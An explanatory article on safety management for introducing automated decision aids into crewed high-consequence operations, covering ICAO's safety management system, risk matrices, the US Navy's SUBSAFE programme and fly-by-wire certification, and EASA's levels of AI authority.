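# Safety management frameworks for introducing automated decision aids into crewed high-consequence operations

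## Safety management and the introduction of a decision aid

A safety management framework is the set of rules, authorities and working arrangements under which people decide whether a dangerous operation may go ahead, and on what terms it may change. Airlines, air traffic control centres, nuclear power stations and submarine fleets work under one. The framework applies when an organisation adds a decision aid, meaning electronic equipment that informs, warns or advises a crew, or acts for it. The crew are the people who operate the system in real time, whether on board or in a control room.

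An air traffic control centre might want to give its controllers a new tool. Each controller watches one sector of airspace on a screen and talks to pilots by radio, keeping aircraft a required distance apart. The tool uses the same radar tracks to work out which aircraft will come too close to each other, then displays a new heading for one of them. The controller agrees or disagrees with the heading and speaks to the pilot. The tool cannot move an aircraft. What does the centre have to show before anyone switches the tool on?

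Before introducing the tool, the centre needs to know that the software computes correct headings, what could happen if a heading is wrong, whether a busy controller would notice the error, and how the sector would operate if the tool failed. Someone must then have the authority to accept the remaining risk. No single organisation has all of this knowledge, so the change needs a safety management framework as well as software testing.

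### The four components of a safety management system

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation. Its member States must require airlines, air traffic service providers, aircraft manufacturers and several other kinds of organisation to run a safety management system (SMS). An SMS is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking that the controls work and training its people. The rules are in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO, and ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) sets out the latest changes. ICAO divides an SMS into four components, which contain twelve elements in total.

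The safety policy, objectives and resources component establishes who makes safety decisions. The provider names an accountable executive, appoints a safety manager whose other duties create no conflict of interest, and defines which levels of management may judge a risk tolerable. For the heading tool, the provider has to do this before the analysis starts. If the manager who promised the tool's savings can also accept its risks, the centre has a weakness that later testing cannot fix. The component also covers the emergency response plan, which may need rewriting if controllers come to depend on the tool.

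Under safety risk management, the provider identifies hazards, then analyses, assesses and controls their risks. ICAO now also expects providers to look for hazards at their internal and external interfaces, and a heading tool has many of these. The radar feed may come from one supplier and the wind forecast from another, and the neighbouring centre receives aircraft on headings that its staff did not expect.

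Safety assurance covers the measurement of safety performance, the management of change and the continual improvement of the SMS. *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* (2022), by researchers at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains how the management of change connects assurance to risk management. Assurance staff watch the organisation and its surroundings for changes that could bring new risks or weaken existing controls, and pass what they find to risk management. They therefore identify a planned tool and refer it to risk management, which deals with its risks. After the tool enters service, assurance staff check that the documented controls work in practice.

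Safety promotion means training and communication. The provider has to explain why it is introducing or changing a safety procedure, which for a new tool means telling controllers its purpose and weaknesses. The training that ICAO requires under this heading prepares people for their duties within the SMS. A project team can easily overlook that controllers also need training in how to work with the tool, which the team has to plan separately as a risk control.

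All four components can exist on paper and have little effect. *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* reports that observers often find SMSs bureaucratic, remote from actual operations and too concerned with preventing departures from procedure. It contrasts "work as done" with "work as imagined". If participants in a hazard meeting start from the written procedure, they will assume that the controller reads each recommendation, checks it and then speaks. At the evening peak she may do something else, and the hazards will come from that difference.

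### The editions that apply

ICAO's council adopted Amendment 2 to Annex 19 on 23 June 2025 and set it to become applicable on 26 November 2026. Dandy Booksellers' listing for *Annex 19* gives the printed edition containing the amendment as the third, dated November 2025.

The companion guidance is less settled. The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) predates the amendment by seven years. In *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, Belshaw (2026) told the international federation of air traffic controllers that the fifth edition had been delayed to the first half of 2026 and that work was under way to have it ready before the November date. ICAO's implementation website still lists the fourth. ICAO has already moved the guidance on collecting and analysing safety data, with much new material, into its *Safety Intelligence Manual (Doc 10159)*.

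A project team should read its national regulations first, because an ICAO standard applies to an air traffic centre through national law and does not bind a State where that State has notified a difference from it. ICAO expected service providers to need one to two years to update their processes, and two to five years for the new provisions on measuring safety performance.

### Managing safety, certifying a product, approving a change

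People new to the field tend to run together three activities that have different subjects.

A safety management system (SMS) applies to an operator, meaning the organisation that runs the service, such as an airline or an air traffic provider. A sound SMS is evidence that the operator knows how to handle risk, but it is not evidence about any particular tool.

To get a product certified, its supplier shows an authority that the design meets published requirements. An aircraft must be certified to fly, but whether a controller's tool needs its own certificate depends on the State's rules.

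Approving a change concerns one piece of equipment in one operation: this tool, in this sector, with these controllers and these procedures.

| Activity | What people examine | Who does the work | Who accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing an operator's safety | The organisation's standing arrangements | The operator | The State authority that oversees the operator |
| Certifying a product | A design, against published requirements | The supplier | The certifying authority, where the rules call for a certificate |
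| Approving a change | One aid in one operation | The operator, using the supplier's evidence | A named manager at the operator, and the regulator where the rules require its approval |

Success in one of these does not guarantee success in the others. Suppose the heading tool meets every requirement with radar that refreshes every five seconds, and the centre then installs it in a sector where the radar refreshes every twelve seconds. The tool is the same and the centre's SMS may be excellent, but nobody has shown that the tool is safe to use in that sector.

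The State links the three. ICAO requires each State to maintain a State safety programme, the laws, policies and activities by which it manages aviation safety nationally. Under that programme, the State's authorities check that people and organisations meet the requirements before they use a licence, certificate or approval, and keep inspecting them afterwards. They also judge whether each air traffic provider's SMS is acceptable. But ICAO states in a note to the annex that none of the annex's provisions is meant to transfer a provider's responsibilities to the State, so a centre with its regulator's approval is still responsible for the risk of its tool.

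ICAO's list of organisations that must run an SMS includes those that design or manufacture aircraft, engines and propellers, but not companies that write software for control rooms. Amendment 2 adds a recommendation that States periodically review whether to extend the requirement to further sectors, which leaves the decision to each State. Where a State has not extended it, the centre has to use its contract with the supplier to get the information it needs, including development records, known faults and notice of every update. Without this information, the centre's staff cannot assess the hazards at the boundary between the two organisations.

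Other industries divide the work differently. The US Navy's submarine programmes, for example, give technical authorities unusual power to refuse.

### Hazard, severity, likelihood and residual risk

ICAO defines a hazard as a condition or object with the potential to cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident. People often confuse a hazard with its consequence. In the manual's example, a fifteen-knot wind blowing straight down the runway improves take-off and landing performance. The same wind blowing across the runway is a hazard, loss of lateral control is an immediate outcome, and an aircraft leaving the side of the runway is a further consequence.

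One hazard of the heading tool might be that it displays a heading calculated from an out-of-date aircraft position. The consequences range from a moment's extra work for a controller who notices the error to two aircraft passing too close to each other or colliding.

Assessors rate each risk on two scales. Severity is the harm one might reasonably expect, taking into account the worst foreseeable situation. ICAO's example scale runs from A, catastrophic, with multiple deaths or the loss of the aircraft, to E, negligible. Workload counts as harm on this scale. If the crew is under so much strain that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely, the rating is B, hazardous, even when no one is hurt. A smaller but still significant loss of the crew's ability to cope is rated C, major.

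Likelihood is rated from 5 (frequent) to 1 (extremely improbable) and refers to the consequence. For example, the tool might use an old position every week while a collision from that cause remained very unlikely.

A risk matrix combines the two ratings. Merging two of the manual's example tables gives this:

| Likelihood | A Catastrophic | B Hazardous | C Major | D Minor | E Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
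| 5 Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4 Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3 Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2 Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1 Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

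Suppose the centre's team rates a collision caused by an out-of-date position as remote and catastrophic, or 3A. That is intolerable, so the centre must reduce the risk or stop. ICAO groups the possible measures into avoidance, reduction and segregation. The centre could avoid the risk by keeping the tool out of the sector. It could reduce the risk by having the software blank the recommendation whenever the position is older than a set limit. It could use segregation by keeping a separate collision warning running on different data, so that one fault does not disable both. The team adopts the last two measures and re-rates the likelihood as improbable, which makes the risk 2A.

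The residual risk, at 2A, is tolerable, which is weaker than acceptable, so a manager may still have to decide to take it on. No cell in the catastrophic column is acceptable as it stands, however small the likelihood. Under this example scheme, someone must therefore always justify the risk of an aid whose errors could contribute to a collision.

Controls introduce hazards of their own, and ICAO tells assessors to look for them. For example, if a recommendation disappears at the busiest moment, the controller has to work out the heading unaided. If the team expects this to happen occasionally and to significantly reduce her ability to cope, it records a new risk rated 4C (tolerable), which needs its own controls.

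The matrix is easy to fill in badly for a new aid. ICAO's example wording for "improbable" is "very unlikely to occur (not known to have occurred)". No accident is known to have occurred with a tool that nobody has used, so a careless team can rate the probability as 2 merely because it has no experience with the tool. ICAO does warn that a judgement of tolerability should take into account the quality of the data behind it. It also concedes that human performance varies in ways that are difficult or impossible to predict, which complicates both ratings. The step from 3A to 2A in the example rests on a belief that the blanking works and that the controller will respond well to it, and the evidence for that belief has to come from outside the matrix.

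### What counts as a decision aid

A decision aid is equipment that gives a crew information, warnings or recommended actions, or that carries out actions the crew can override. Examples include a display of predicted aircraft positions, an alarm, the heading tool, and an autopilot that a pilot can disconnect. Both conventional software and trained models can qualify, because the definition depends only on what the equipment does for the crew.

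Developers sometimes argue that an aid is safe because it "only advises": the controller stays in charge and can reject a wrong recommendation. This argument has some merit. ICAO counts people as a solution to safety risks as well as a source of them, and a controller can prevent an accident by rejecting a bad heading.

A decision aid is useful only if it changes what controllers do, and the centre is buying this one because it expects them to act on it. A wrong heading reaches the aircraft the same way as a right one, when the controller reads it from the screen and radios it to the pilot. To stop a wrong heading, she needs time, a reason to check, and some independent sign that it is wrong. If she has to work out every heading herself to check the tool, it saves her no work. In practice she will check some headings and trust others, and the team has to find out which.

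An aid can also do harm without giving wrong advice. When the tool displays nothing, a controller may assume that no aircraft are in conflict. A correct recommendation can distract her from a more urgent problem elsewhere in the sector. The controller's right to override the aid is a risk control like any other, so the centre needs evidence that it works.

### The order of work

Introducing an aid involves roughly the following tasks, and a team goes back to an earlier one whenever a test reveals a new hazard.

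1. Set the scope of the change and establish who can refuse it.
2. Define what the aid may do, identify the hazards and rate the effects of its errors.
3. Write down the safety criteria, the measurable conditions the change must meet.
4. Gather technical evidence about the software or the trained model.
5. Test the crew and the aid together, in simulation and then on live data that the crew does not act on.
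6. Assemble the safety case (the structured argument that the aid is safe enough for its stated use), and obtain acceptance of the residual risk and any approval the regulator requires.
7. Put the aid into service, monitor it, and reassess it after every later change.

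## Deciding what the programme covers and who can refuse approval

Before a team can judge a new decision aid, its organisation must decide which safety programme covers the aid and who can refuse to approve it. The US Navy faced both questions when it began using computers to help steer its submarines and control their depth. It already had a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, but its engineers had written the rules for hull steel, pipes and valves.

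### The loss of USS Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, 112 of them naval personnel and 17 of them civilians.

Nobody knows exactly why the submarine was lost. Sullivan gave a congressional committee the Navy's reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). One or more brazed joints in the seawater piping probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze in the pipes, and the air came through too slowly to lift the flooding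 submarine.

The Navy had been warned. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last shipyard period, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard. If the others were like those tested, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. Because the sample was small, the plausible range is wide, roughly 250 to 600, and even that assumes the inspectors chose joints at random. But even 250 is a large number of bad joints, and the submarine went to sea with them.

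*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) recounts that, besides the problem with the joint, the investigators found deficient specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures. Records of the work done on the submarine and of its critical materials appeared to be incomplete or missing.

### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy set up SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the sinking, and issued its certification criterion that December. It changed the criterion 37 times before putting the rules into a manual in 1974. The programme is meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull keeps the sea out and that the submarine can recover from flooding.

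In practice, that phrase means that the submarine meets a fixed set of requirements and that someone can prove it. It does not stand for a failure rate. NASA (2002) studied the programme for lessons it could apply to human space flight and found no significant use of probabilistic risk assessment.

Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor, and mission success is not one of SUBSAFE's aims. Leveson argues that this narrow scope makes SUBSAFE more acceptable and practical, because the extra rigour applies only to what a submarine needs to surface and get home in an emergency.

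To apply the rules, the Navy draws a certification boundary around the structures, systems and components critical for keeping water out or recovering from a flood, and records them in Boundary Books. The boundary includes a seawater pipe, for example, but not the galley oven.

Suppose a shipyard must replace a valve in a seawater pipe on a certified submarine. Material control begins with the purchase contract, which must state the right requirements for the valve. Staff inspect the valve on arrival, then mark and store it. The organisation that installs the valve is ultimately responsible for using the correct one and fitting it correctly.

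Opening the pipe disturbs something the Navy has already certified, so the job comes under re-entry control. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone authorises and plans the work, and identifies the standards it must meet.
2. The workers follow written instructions and sign for what they did.
3. An independent person reviews the records of the work for completeness.
4. Reviewers check that the test records are accurate and complete.
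5. The re-entry closes only when every certification connected with it is correct and complete.

The same procedure applies to work that might change the approved configuration. The procedure is meant to return the disturbed area to a fully certified condition.

The records from such a job are objective quality evidence, which the Navy, as cited by NASA, defines as a statement of fact, in numbers or in words, about the quality of a product or service, based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. For the valve, this would include the material record, the test forms, the workers' signatures and any approved departure from the specification. A supervisor's remark that the fitter is the best in the yard would not qualify. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work that lacks such evidence, however skilled the workers or good the result. The Navy keeps the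 evidence for the life of the submarine.

Certified equipment also wears out, so the Navy schedules inspections and tests of critical items. It can forbid a submarine to submerge if the requirements are unmet and nobody has approved a waiver.

SUBSAFE uses two kinds of audit. A ship audit, which the Navy calls a certification audit, takes place when a yard finishes building a submarine or completes major maintenance on it. Auditors examine a planned sample of the SUBSAFE work on that submarine, including some of the installed equipment. In a facility audit, or functional audit, they examine an organisation's policies, procedures and practices and watch its people at work. Shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters all undergo facility audits. *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015) gives a two-year interval between these audits for firms authorised to work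 aboard submarines. Both kinds of audit are necessary because a well-run yard can still make a bad weld, and a submarine's sample can pass while the yard's procedures are getting worse.

### Who can stop a certification

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships, divides authority over submarine safety among separate offices. The programme manager for a group of submarines is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance with SUBSAFE. A technical authority sets the technical requirements and decides whether to allow departures from them. The submarine safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits compliance.

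When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the certification package to a senior certifying official. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must be present and agree with the package. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the issue. After the trials, the submarine needs another review before it may operate without restriction.

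In the Navy's submarine programme, a programme manager cannot waive a requirement he finds too expensive. He has to ask the technical authority, whose engineers must identify the risk and judge it acceptable. In *A Culture of Safety*, Eccles (2014) calls this arrangement a "balanced separation of authorities" and argues that the Navy's principles apply beyond submarines.

The separation has limits. In late 2002 one admiral headed both the office that acquired new submarines and the directorate that contained the safety office. NASA judged the safety office independent, but its separate reporting line to the top of the Navy ran through that same admiral. The technical authority was better protected because it belonged to a different directorate under a different admiral.

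The safety office is also younger than SUBSAFE. The Navy created it in September 1985, after ordering an evaluation of the whole programme in 1984. The new office's audits found discrepancies, and some SUBSAFE components broke down. A senior review group then found that past success had encouraged complacency. People had begun to treat standards as goals and were lax about some aspects of submarine configuration.

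### Electronic steering and depth control

In a fly-by-wire submarine, the crew's steering and depth commands go to computers, which move the rudder and the diving planes (the fins that tilt the boat up or down). The Navy wanted crews to be able to override this decision aid at all times.

The Seawolf class had a limited version of fly-by-wire, and its crew could disconnect the computers and return to a traditional, fully hydraulic system. The Virginia class was the first to rely mainly on fly-by-wire. On such a submarine, a software fault could contribute to an accident even if every pipe joint was sound.

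NAVSEA brought together people from the technical authority, the safety office and the programme manager's office to work out a basis for certifying the software. According to NASA, they examined how the software interacted with the systems inside the existing boundaries, especially steering and diving. They then wrote ten rules for controlling critical functions such as flood control, manoeuvring and the emergency ballast blow. An overarching rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine from the crew. The Navy also commissioned a survey of good practice in the aviation industry, but by December 2002 it had not yet worked the findings into its own process.

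In 2004 NAVSEA issued a separate requirements manual for fly-by-wire ship control. Schaffer gives the objective as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the system will neither cause a casualty (the Navy's word for a serious failure or accident) nor prevent recovery from flooding or a jammed control surface. The objective therefore covers both software that starts an emergency, for example by commanding a dive nobody ordered, and software that works normally for years and then fails to raise the bow when the engine room is flooding.

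The programme focuses on the electronic hardware and software that process safety-critical functions and data. Data has to be included because a correct program that receives a wrong depth reading can still steer the submarine wrongly. NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2019), a guide for the officials who supervise shipbuilders, describes the programme as an addition to traditional certification. The programme runs from design through testing and certification to maintenance, and applies to every later change. In 2019 it covered only the Virginia and Seawolf classes.

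### What carries over from pipes to software

Much of the SUBSAFE method works for software with little alteration. Engineers can draw a boundary around safety-critical code, auditors can visit a software supplier as they would a foundry, and code changes can go through something like re-entry control. But software has no equivalent of the material certificate, in which a steel mill records an alloy's measured composition and strength, because a finished program has no comparable properties from which engineers could predict so much of its behaviour.

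| What the Navy needs to know | Evidence for a pipe joint | Nearest equivalent for software | What the software evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the material right? | Certificate of composition and strength | Record of the source code and tools that produced the program | Whether the code does the right thing |
| Is the right item installed? | Markings, receipt inspection, installer's signature | Version number and checksum, compared with the approved release | Whether the approved release is free of serious faults |
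| Is it sound? | Ultrasonic and pressure tests | Reviews, analysis and test results | Behaviour in situations nobody tested |
| Has it stayed sound? | Periodic inspection for wear and corrosion | Checks on the hardware and for unauthorised changes | Whether crews now use it in ways the designers did not expect |
| Did repair work restore it? | Closed re-entry record | Change record and repeated tests | Side effects on functions nobody retested |

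Engineers can also infer less from a successful test of software than from one of hardware. If a pipe holds at high pressure, they can expect it to hold at lower pressure. A program that responds correctly to rudder orders of ten and twenty degrees may still fail at fifteen, because one faulty line of code can affect that value alone.

Software faults are also distributed differently from faults in brazed joints. Workers brazed Thresher's joints one at a time, so some were good and some bad, and inspectors could learn something about the rest from a sample. Every copy of a software release contains the same faults, so inspecting more submarines will not reveal a better or worse copy, and a backup computer running the same program may fail at the same moment as the main one.

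The largest gap may be in the requirements. Signed records prove that someone followed a specification, so their value depends on whether the specification is good. The Navy could draw on generations of earlier submarines to specify pipes and hulls. But NASA found that ship specifications given to Electric Boat, the yard that designed the Virginia class, had little or no software content, so the yard's software team had to write that part.

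Electric Boat tried to make up for this by supervising its suppliers closely. It required them to provide development plans, hazard analyses and test reports, and it stationed its own software staff at their sites. Safety staff took part in the peer reviews. Navy laboratories also checked the critical ship control software independently, but they worked within the development team and did not report separately to higher management, so the separation between checkers and developers was weaker at that stage than at final certification. Other industries obtain this kind of evidence through software development standards and assurance levels, which set how demanding the checks on a component must be.

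Even a complete file on the software leaves out the crew, whose responses a material record for a pipe never had to cover. Schaffer lists among the Navy's recent lessons that humans are still part of the system, in both design and operation, and that the computer's behaviour drives the human response.

### How documentary evidence has failed

SUBSAFE depends heavily on records. Schaffer describes three failures in handling them, all involving material for critical submarine systems.

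The misread pipe specification began with a 1987 military document. It told buyers to order commercial-grade pipe made to a standard from ASTM, which publishes standards for materials, and to have additional tests done. The ASTM and Navy requirements were nearly the same at first, but over the years ASTM made some tests optional and dropped others, while the Navy still wanted them all. Pipe distributors thought the revisions meant they could stop doing those tests. The Navy's receiving inspectors made the same mistake, so numerous shipments passed inspection and went into submarines without all the required tests. The Navy then had to judge whether the pipe was acceptable in each place it had been installed.

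In this case, honest and accurate records could still omit a required test, and a second check did not help because the inspectors shared the distributors' mistake. A software team runs the same risk when its requirements cite an outside standard, or its program uses an outside code library, without specifying the version, because someone else can then change what the team has promised.

The low-aluminium alloy had a more complicated cause. The metal, a mixture of nickel, copper and aluminium, gets most of its strength from a heat treatment that depends on the aluminium. Some aluminium burns off when melting starts, so a major supplier used to add a little extra at the end of the ingot that melted first. The supplier stopped doing this after noticing that workers cut off that end anyway to square the ingot. More of the ingot was now weak and needed cutting off, but nobody retrained the operator,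 who kept cutting only enough to make it square.

The tests missed the problem partly because the supplier took its chemical sample too far from the cut end to include the weak metal. The supplier also heat-treated the metal at ideal times and temperatures, which got the most strength out of the available aluminium. Later manufacturers, such as makers of fasteners, used the minimum treatment, and their products fell short of the required strength. The Navy had to run many hardness tests and statistical studies to be assured that not all of the suspect metal had gone into critical applications.

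Here the measurements were genuine but came from the wrong place and from unusually favourable conditions. A developer can make the same mistake by testing a decision aid on clean, recent sensor data and then installing it where the data arrives late or with gaps. The supplier's change, which looked harmless by itself, did damage because another step in the process depended on the old practice and nobody checked that step.

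The falsified records came from Bristol Alloys, a distributor. While deciding whether a part was acceptable, someone asked both the distributor and the original mill for the same material record, and the two did not match. Investigators found widespread falsification. The company had altered existing evidence to show different sizes or lengths so that it would cover later orders. The government barred the company and its principals from contracts, and the owner went to jail. The shipbuilder physically inspected material it had already received and found many substitutions. It replaced some items and accepted others after extensive engineering evaluation.

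The definition of objective quality evidence requires facts that others can verify, but people believed these false records until somebody compared them with another source. An organisation buying an aid can make a similar comparison by rerunning a sample of the supplier's tests, or by getting the original data directly from the laboratory that produced it.

### How much of the loss record belongs to SUBSAFE

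Sullivan counted 16 US submarines lost to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, while Leveson lists 15. Between the start of the SUBSAFE programme and Sullivan's testimony in 2003, the only loss was USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy had shortened her overhaul and put off the required inspections. Leveson, writing nearly fifty years after the programme started, reported that no certified submarine had been lost.

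At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years to 2003, and it lost one, which is far too few to explain by luck. But this comparison assumes that, without SUBSAFE, losses would have continued at the average rate of the previous half-century, and the dates in Leveson's list make that doubtful. Twelve of the 15 losses she lists happened by the end of 1944. Only three, USS Cochino, USS Stickleback and Thresher, happened between 1945 and 1963.

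At the post-1945 rate, the expected number of losses in 40 years would be six or seven. If losses occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at most one is about 1 per cent. This comparison slightly favours the programme because the Navy started SUBSAFE in response to the loss of Thresher, so the "before" period was bound to end with a loss. Leaving Thresher out reduces the expected number to between four and five and raises the chance of at most one to about 7 per cent. A serious comparison would also need to account for how many submarines the Navy had and how long they spent at sea.

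A fair comparison of losses before and after SUBSAFE would also need the cause of each loss. Sullivan said that Scorpion was lost for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed, and Leveson reports that the most likely cause was the explosion of one of its own torpedoes. It is fair to exclude Scorpion on those grounds, provided that earlier losses from causes outside SUBSAFE's scope are excluded too. The count of 16 includes non-combat losses of every kind.

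SUBSAFE probably prevented some losses from flooding, because it led to better control of joints and materials, and the Navy fixed specific weaknesses found after Thresher sank, including the emergency blow system. But the record cannot show how many losses the programme prevented or which part of it prevented them, because submarine design changed over the same decades and the separate safety office did not exist for the first 22 years. The record also ends in 2003, so it is no evidence for the fly-by-wire programme, whose manual dates from 2004.

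### Extending a programme, adding one, or using ordinary procurement

An organisation introducing a decision aid has much the same choices as the Navy had. It can extend an existing safety programme to cover the aid, so that the authorities, the auditors and the power to refuse approval are in place from the first day. The Navy began this way, and in 2003 Sullivan still cited fly-by-wire as an example of SUBSAFE adapting to new technology. But people who know welds may ask for the software equivalent of weld records and be satisfied when they get them. Each extension also makes the programme less focused, which matters if Leveson is right that its narrow focus is part of why people accept it.

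A sister programme has its own requirements and experts but can share the existing authorities. The Navy had already started one in February 1964 to protect people in deep-diving vehicles and similar systems, and in 2002 that programme had the same technical authority and safety office as SUBSAFE. The fly-by-wire programme shares SUBSAFE's annual awareness training, which ends with an exam and is mandatory for everyone from entry-level workers to three-star admirals. The drawback of a separate programme is that one safety function can fall under two programmes. On a Virginia-class submarine, recovery from flooding involves pipes and valves under SUBSAFE and computers under the fly-by-wire programme, so somebody has to check that they work together.

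Whoever writes the new requirements also has to decide how specific to make them. SUBSAFE specifies both what contractors must achieve and how. The international Naval Submarine Code sets goals and leaves the method to the designer, which suits technology without a long history but relies more on the reviewers' judgement. Hemsley's *Engineering Safety Assurance for Concept Level Submarine Design* describes a review in which experienced engineers checked an early submarine design against 110 of the code's regulations. They graded the design green, amber or red against each regulation, or grey where there was too little information. The grades showed how well the design covered the safety goals, but Hemsley states that they were not an opinion that the design was safe.

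Ordinary procurement, with a contract and an acceptance test, is the cheapest choice. It is reasonable for an aid whose errors cannot contribute to a serious accident, but the organisation has to analyse the hazards to know that. An organisation can also make procurement stricter without creating a full certification programme. For example, NAVSEA requires buyers for all types of ship to use approved sources for critical safety items, which are parts whose failure could cause death or the loss of the ship. For software, approving the source gives some confidence in the developer but does not show what the program will do. The submarine programmes did not cover surface ships such as the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after her crew became confused about the steering controls.

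Anyone given the power to refuse approval needs enough knowledge to use it. NAVSEA requires the engineering departments that supervise its shipbuilders to have a named fly-by-wire contact with expert knowledge of the system and its certification requirements. Sullivan told Congress that NAVSEA had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, for a net gain of only 300, and that he was still worried about its ability to oversee submarine work. An air traffic provider could quickly copy the Navy's separation of authorities, but if nobody in its new technical authority can understand the supplier's software evidence, the authority will have little choice but to accept the supplier's claims.

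## Defining the aid's authority and rating the effects of its errors

Once an organisation has settled who can refuse a decision aid, its engineers must write down what the aid may do, because the hazard ratings depend on that description. A false reading on a display may delay a controller by a few seconds, while the same reading in equipment that moves a control surface can pitch an aircraft towards the ground.

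### The concept of operations

Engineers call this description a concept of operations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and aviation equipment for the European Union, set out what it should contain in a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, known as Issue 02. The paper covers trained models, but most of the list would suit conventional software too. EASA expects the applicant, meaning the company that wants approval, to record:

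- who will use the system, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed training
- the goals and main tasks the users will pursue with it
- how the work divides between user and system, and how the two interact
- operating scenarios, including ones in which the system performs badly
- the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work
- risks and limitations already known

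For the air traffic heading tool, the users are controllers qualified in one sector. The operational domain would cover the radar's refresh interval, the range of altitudes, the types of aircraft and the weather. The document should also record how some of these limits depend on one another. For example, the strongest wind the tool can handle may be lower for slow aircraft than for fast ones.

The component that contains a trained model needs a more detailed version of the same list, called the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives one for a collision-avoidance system, starting from the concept of operations. Developers use the extra detail to decide which data to collect. If the document leaves out thunderstorms, nobody will collect examples of controllers steering traffic around them, and the model will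 enter service without having been trained on any.

EASA also expects applicants to involve user representatives in planning, design, testing and approval, and to document their participation. For example, a controller might point out that during the evening peak she would read out two headings in one breath, which the engineers had not considered.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants early what the system should not be used for. For the heading tool, the answer might include aircraft that have declared an emergency, aircraft flying in formation, and any sector whose radar refreshes every twelve seconds. A prohibition in a manual depends on people remembering it. If the software can detect the condition, blanking the recommendation is a stronger control, and the centre can test it.

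### Who decides and who acts

EASA grades systems that contain trained models by how the user and the system share authority. Authority here means the ability to make a decision without the other's approval. The table lists the levels in Issue 02. The examples for levels 1B to 3A are EASA's own.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Test for reaching this level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
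| 1A Human augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Does it improve what the user perceives or understands? | A display of predicted aircraft positions |
| 1B Human assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Does it support a decision? | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A Cooperation | Carries out actions, and some decisions, under the user's direction | Full | Does it decide or act automatically? | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
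| 2B Collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Can it take over some decisions and redivide the tasks in real time? | A virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot |
| 3A Safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person on call | Limited, after an alert | Can the user override it only where safety requires? | A drone fleet whose operator ends one flight after an alert |
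| 3B Non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | Is there no user in the operation at all? | A drone flight that nobody supervises |

The applicant classifies the system by the main task it shares with the user. If several levels apply, the highest counts, and when in doubt the applicant must assume the higher one. This classification is fixed, so a virtual co-pilot remains at 2B even on a flight where it only reads out weather reports.

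The boundary between levels 1B and 2A is less clear than it appears in the table. Suppose the pilot presses a button to accept a suggested frequency, and the system then tunes the radio. Under one passage of Issue 02, automatic execution is level 2A even when the user has made the decision. Under a note in the same section, automatic execution is allowed at level 1 and does not affect the classification. The rule about doubt would put the radio aid at 2A, but an applicant who wanted less work could cite the note to argue for 1B.

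The heading tool is at level 1B. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) lists FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, among the finalists in an EASA competition. Its manufacturer states that the pilot remains the decision-maker, so by that description it is also at level 1B. The level does not measure how much harm a bad comparison could do, since a level 1B aid can contribute to a collision and a level 2B aid might manage only cabin lighting.

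EASA therefore uses the level together with a grade based on how dangerous a failure would be. In Issue 02, it also said that, because experience was limited, it would at first refuse any machine-learning component that needed one of the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft equipment. For unsupervised learning, in which the model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only the least demanding safety-related grade.

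Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, holds that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority. That view would rule out any aid at level 2B or above in an airliner, however good the evidence for it.

### What the June 2026 draft changes

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described the draft as the last concept paper planned under its current programme. The draft adds guidance for level 3, which Issue 02 only defined, and covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

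The scale now also has a level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, direct contact with a user separates level 1 from level 0. The post describes levels 1A to 3B in much the same terms as Issue 02, so classifications made under that issue should usually still hold.

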